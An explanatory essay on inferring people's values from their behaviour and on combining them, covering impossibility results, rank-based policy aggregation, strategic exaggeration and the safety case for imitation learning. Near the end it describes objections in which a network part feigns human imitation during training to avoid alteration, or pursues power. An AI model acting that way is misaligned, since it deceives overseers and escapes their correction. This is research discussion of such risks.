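Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour fits many utility functions. A hiker who always walks north may want to reach the hut there, or may just like walking north. Both explanations fit every recorded walk, but they predict different walks if the hut moves south. Rawat and Rust note that observing people in two sufficiently different environments can show which explanation is right, if the people are rational.

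Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of observation is enough to infer people's values if people may be irrational in unknown ways. They describe a person as a set of values plus a "planner", a rule that turns values into behaviour, mistakes included. An observer sees only the behaviour. A resident who asks for a pool may like pools and choose well, hate pools and choose as badly as possible, or not care and say "pool" out of habit. Any set of values is compatible with any behaviour, because a planner can ignore the values and always produce that behaviour.

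Knowing exactly how a person's mind works wouldn't reveal their values either. In an example from Armstrong, an agent presses one button until somebody flips a switch, and a different button afterwards. The switch may have overridden what the agent wants, freed it from a constraint, or changed its tastes. All three explanations fit the agent's complete program.

When explanations fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. A program for someone's behaviour needs only a few extra lines to add that the person wants exactly what they do. A few lines can also reverse both the values and the planner that turns them into behaviour, so any realistic account is about as simple as its exact opposite. Realistic accounts are probably longer than the absurd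 ones, because they must specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim that realistic accounts are longer is a conjecture, and the whole argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since an artificial one could make any chosen explanation short.

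If no values can be ruled out, then for any policy a system adopts, there are values under which it loses at least half the maximum that any policy could lose.

### Replies to the impossibility result

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often guess one another's wishes correctly. They infer that people share assumptions about what others want and how others go wrong, and that people can't have learned these assumptions from observation alone. In an online discussion of the argument, one reader objected that there are plenty of natural assumptions, for example that someone who picks up a knife and makes a sandwich presumably didn't want to stab themselves. Armstrong replied that a few constraints like this exclude many absurd values but leave many others, and that nobody had stated the necessary assumptions in enough detail.

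The assumptions can at least be weaker than perfect rationality, as *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) points out. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried assuming either that people are close to optimal, or that the system already knows what they want in some tasks and can learn their biases there to apply to other tasks. They simulated short-sighted, overconfident and otherwise biased agents moving around a grid, and trained a neural network to learn how each agent planned. Learning the biases sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong ones. But the network planned less accurately than an exact method, which reduced performance far more than learning the biases improved it. Better networks could reduce that loss but would not remove the need for assumptions.

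Questioning people doesn't avoid the problem, because an answer is also behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which reordering the questions changed how people assessed their own values.

Adding up utilities also requires knowing how strongly each person prefers one option to another. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people who are still discovering what they like, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. If all we know is that the viewer's choices improve until they are nearly optimal on average, a system can find good options by copying the latest choice, but no method can reliably recover how much better one option is than another. If the viewer instead follows the logistic choice model and gradually learns their true utilities, the frequencies of their choices reveal those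 differences. Without a model of how people choose, a system learns little more than each person's favourite, which an imitator already learns.

Inferring people's values from their choices requires an assumption about how to separate values from mistakes. An imitator can act without one, but anyone who claims that it serves people's values must make a similar assumption, that people's choices are mostly good for them.

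### Ranking policies instead of adding utilities

Suppose a system has inferred everyone's utilities correctly except for their units. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, point out that doubling one person's utilities doesn't change that person's best policy, but it can change which policy has the highest sum. They therefore replace utilities with ranks.

A policy determines how often the system will be in each situation and take each action there. Alamdari and colleagues treat these frequencies as the coordinates of a point, so that all possible policies fill a solid with flat sides. A person's score for a policy is the share of the solid's volume containing policies the person likes less. This is also the chance that the person would prefer the policy to one drawn at random from the solid. Changing the unit or zero point of a person's utilities does not affect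 the score.

In the town, the possible policies are the lotteries over three buildings, and the solid is a triangle with one building at each corner. A pool supporter prefers a lottery to the combined building only if the pool's chance is more than nine times the library's. The lotteries this supporter prefers form a sliver along the side between the pool and the combined building, covering a tenth of the triangle.

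| Policy | Score from pool supporters | Score from library supporters | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 100% | 0% | 55% |
| Library | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Combined building | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Frequency matching | 33.6% | 22.5% | 28.6% |

Alamdari and colleagues adapt several voting rules to these scores. Their version of the Borda rule picks the policy with the highest average score, and the max-quantile rule picks the one with the highest minimum score. Both would choose the combined building here. If that building were worth only 5 to everyone, the Borda rule would choose the pool, and the max-quantile rule would choose a policy that gives everyone 5, such as the combined building or a coin toss.

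The max-quantile rule always gives everyone a score of at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent. The proof uses the policy at the solid's centre of mass. For each person, a flat cut through the centre separates the policies they like more from those they like less, and a theorem by Branko Grünbaum shows that each side contains at least 1/e of the volume. The centre doesn't depend on what anyone wants, so the rule usually finds a better policy.

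### How the sum performed in a simulation

Alamdari and colleagues compared the rules in a simulation with five warehouses. A system could inspect one warehouse at a time, and incidents could occur at any it neglected. Each simulated person cared about certain warehouses, and a random factor determined the size of their losses. In one version, five people each cared about a different warehouse, and in the other, ten people cared about random subsets.

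The researchers then rescaled each person's result so that 0 was the worst that any policy could give them and 1 the best. The Gini index measures inequality in these results, so lower is better. The geometric mean is high only if nobody does very badly.

| Rule | Gini index, 5 people | Geometric mean, 5 people | Gini index, 10 people | Geometric mean, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
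| Help the worst-off first | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Most people in whose top 10% it falls | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

Maximising the sum almost ignored one person, because other people's larger numbers outweighed theirs. This is a fault if the numbers are in arbitrary units, since that person was then neglected for no reason. But if some people really do lose many times as much from an incident, it was right to protect them first, and rescaling the results hid the benefit. The comparison also leaves out the sum of the rescaled utilities, which changes of unit wouldn't affect either.

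Ranks also have a weakness, because they depend on which policies are available. Suppose the combined building is worth 5.6 to everyone. Its average score is then 56 per cent, just above the pool's 55 per cent. If an architect submits a second pool design that residents like exactly as much as the first, the combined building's score falls to 54 per cent and the pool beats it.

Later work has looked for other rules that don't depend on units. One is to maximise the product of people's utilities. Doubling one person's utilities doubles the product for every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) tested this rule on simulated people who have to agree on a text. A group can block a policy if it could make all its members better off using only its proportional share of the probability. No group could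 block the policy with the highest product, but groups could easily block the one with the highest sum. However, giving groups proportional influence is a different goal from maximising total utility.

### People who know the system is watching

People have a reason to exaggerate if they know that a system will add up their inferred values. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that watches each person perform a task, infers their values, and then acts to maximise the sum. The paper applies a theorem that Gibbard published in 1978, which implies that any procedure that never rewards strategic behaviour must be a random mixture of procedures that allow just two outcomes and procedures in which one person chooses from a fixed menu. Maximising an inferred sum is not such a mixture, so it can reward strategic behaviour.

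People can also easily calculate how to cheat. A common way of inferring values makes the robot's average behaviour match the average of the demonstrations. Suppose the robot has ten hours a week for gardening and cleaning. Ann would like six hours of gardening and Bob would like four. If both are honest, the robot gardens for five hours. If Ann demonstrates eight hours instead, the average is six, which is what she wants. In general, to get their ideal, a person multiplies it by the number of people, subtracts everyone else's demonstrations, and demonstrates whatever is closest to the result. Fickinger and colleagues prove that a computer can find the best deceptive demonstration efficiently, and in their test it took very little time.

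Alamdari and colleagues are more optimistic about their own ranking rules, which they suggest would be difficult to manipulate in practice. A person would have to act so that the system inferred a false utility function, and that function would have to produce ranks that helped them. Ann's case is a reason for caution, though it concerns a simpler rule.

People have less reason to lie about their values if they have to live with what they demonstrate. Ann is less likely to show eight hours of gardening if she must spend them in her own garden. Let β be how much a person cares about the results of their own actions relative to the robot's. If utilities are whole numbers from 0 to M, Fickinger and colleagues prove that honesty is always best when β is greater than M. For a single choice, a lie then loses the person at least β through their own action and gains them at most M through the robot's.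 Smaller values of β also help. In a plurality vote with three voters and three options, the share of possible preferences that give a voter reason to act strategically falls from a third to a ninth when β rises from 0 to 1.

Systems that imitate people can also be manipulated. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned to converse from people's tweets, and within 24 hours pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such remarks have consequences. The pranksters succeeded partly because their messages were extreme and partly because they sent so many. A system that weighted each person equally and matched how often people make each kind of remark would have limited the damage to the pranksters' share of the population.

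### When a maximiser trusts a bad estimate

Suppose the town could also choose an experimental building that nobody has ever asked for. It would be worth −50 to every resident, but the system estimates its value at 12. The maximiser builds it, because 12 is more than the combined building's 9. The frequency matcher never builds it, because nobody has asked for it, and still averages 5.05.

The system would probably correct such an estimate if residents have often been able to choose this building. In the logistic model with b = 1, someone who valued it at 12 would pick it over a favourite worth 10 about 88 per cent of the time, so constant refusals would soon show that the estimate was too high. The danger is with options missing from the record, because the system has to extrapolate their values. If it applies the same mistaken model to everyone, summing the results won't cancel the error.

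Searching through more options makes matters worse. Suppose there are 1,000 untried buildings, each worth −50, and the errors in their estimated values are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. Each building has about a 0.16 per cent chance of appearing better than the combined building, but the chance that at least one does is about 80 per cent. In that case, a maximiser would choose an untried building over the combined one.

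The wrong theory about people's mistakes can have the same effect. Shah and colleagues imagine a student who underestimates how long a paper will take and has to work late into the night. A system that attributes this to a taste for short-term pleasure might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the paper so that the student can write it again.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the standard models of human behaviour as wrong in most applications, and analyses how much error the inference can tolerate. If every option's estimated value is within e of its true value, the option the system chooses is at most 2e worse than the best one, because the system can overrate the chosen option by at most e and underrate the best by at most e. A single estimate that is wrong by 62 breaks this guarantee for any e below 62, however accurate the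 other estimates are.

An imitator's losses depend on how often it makes mistakes. If a frequency matcher accidentally constructs the experimental building one time in 1,000, its average falls from 5.05 to about 4.99.

### The safety argument for imitation

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter extend this defence to the risk of human extinction, arguing that an advanced imitator of humans would very likely not cause it. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. A system that did both would be easy to tell from a human, so it would be a very poor imitation, and training favours good ones. Cohen and Hutter consider imitators much less dangerous than systems that plan over the long term and that developers train to be as competent as possible.

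Cohen and Hutter reply to six objections, most of which involve part of the imitator starting to pursue a goal of its own. The researcher David Krueger, for example, argues that "achieve this goal by the best possible means" may be a simpler description of someone's behaviour than "achieve it as a human would". An imitator that adopted the simpler description might seize power to ensure success. They answer that even very thorough human work looks nothing like this, so the simpler description fits the data badly.

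A second objection adapts an argument by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. A network might contain a part with its own goal, which imitates humans during training to avoid being altered and pursues the goal later. Cohen and Hutter reply that during training this part could do nothing useful except approve the work of whichever part does the imitating. That approval would not improve accuracy, so further training would tend to erase the part that gives it. They admit that this reply is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

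Avoiding extinction is a much lower standard than serving people's values. The argument also requires the system to imitate whole courses of action. In the valley with two huts, a system that chose each stage as often as the hikers did could still end up in a bog that no hiker had entered. And the argument doesn't cover systems that developers first train to imitate people and then train to maximise a reward, as they do with most chatbots.

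Staying within what people do also has drawbacks. An imitator repeats the mistakes that most people share, and this limit rules out the combined building as well as the experimental one.

### What each approach needs

The maximiser does better than the frequency matcher in the town if every estimate of an option's average utility is within about 1.97 points of the truth. The guarantee then limits its loss to less than 3.95, the gap between 9 and 5.05. Estimates this accurate require a sound model of how people make mistakes, a defensible common scale and little exaggeration. The system must also have no badly misjudged options to choose from, which is harder to check.

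The imitator does better when this last condition fails, as long as people avoid the disastrous options and the system copies people closely enough to avoid those options too. It doesn't need a common scale or a theory of mistakes to act. But it can't do better than a maximiser with accurate estimates, and it may do much worse if people rarely choose the best option.

A cautious designer might let the system maximise only over options that somebody in the record has chosen. In the town, it would build the pool, which averages 5.5, and rule out both the experimental building and the combined one. To find compromises, the system has to learn about options that people like but don't pick first. Fickinger and colleagues propose a robot that works with one person at a time and carries out each action only the first time the person asks for it, so that the person gradually works through their list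 of favourites. With M possible actions, the method's distortion grows no faster than √(M log M), which is about 21 for 100 actions if we ignore constant factors.

It would be easier for the town council to show residents the building with the highest estimated total before construction starts, and ask whether they prefer it to their favourite or to a lottery between the pool and the library. All 100 residents would choose the combined building over the lottery and would reject the experimental one if they understood what it would be like.
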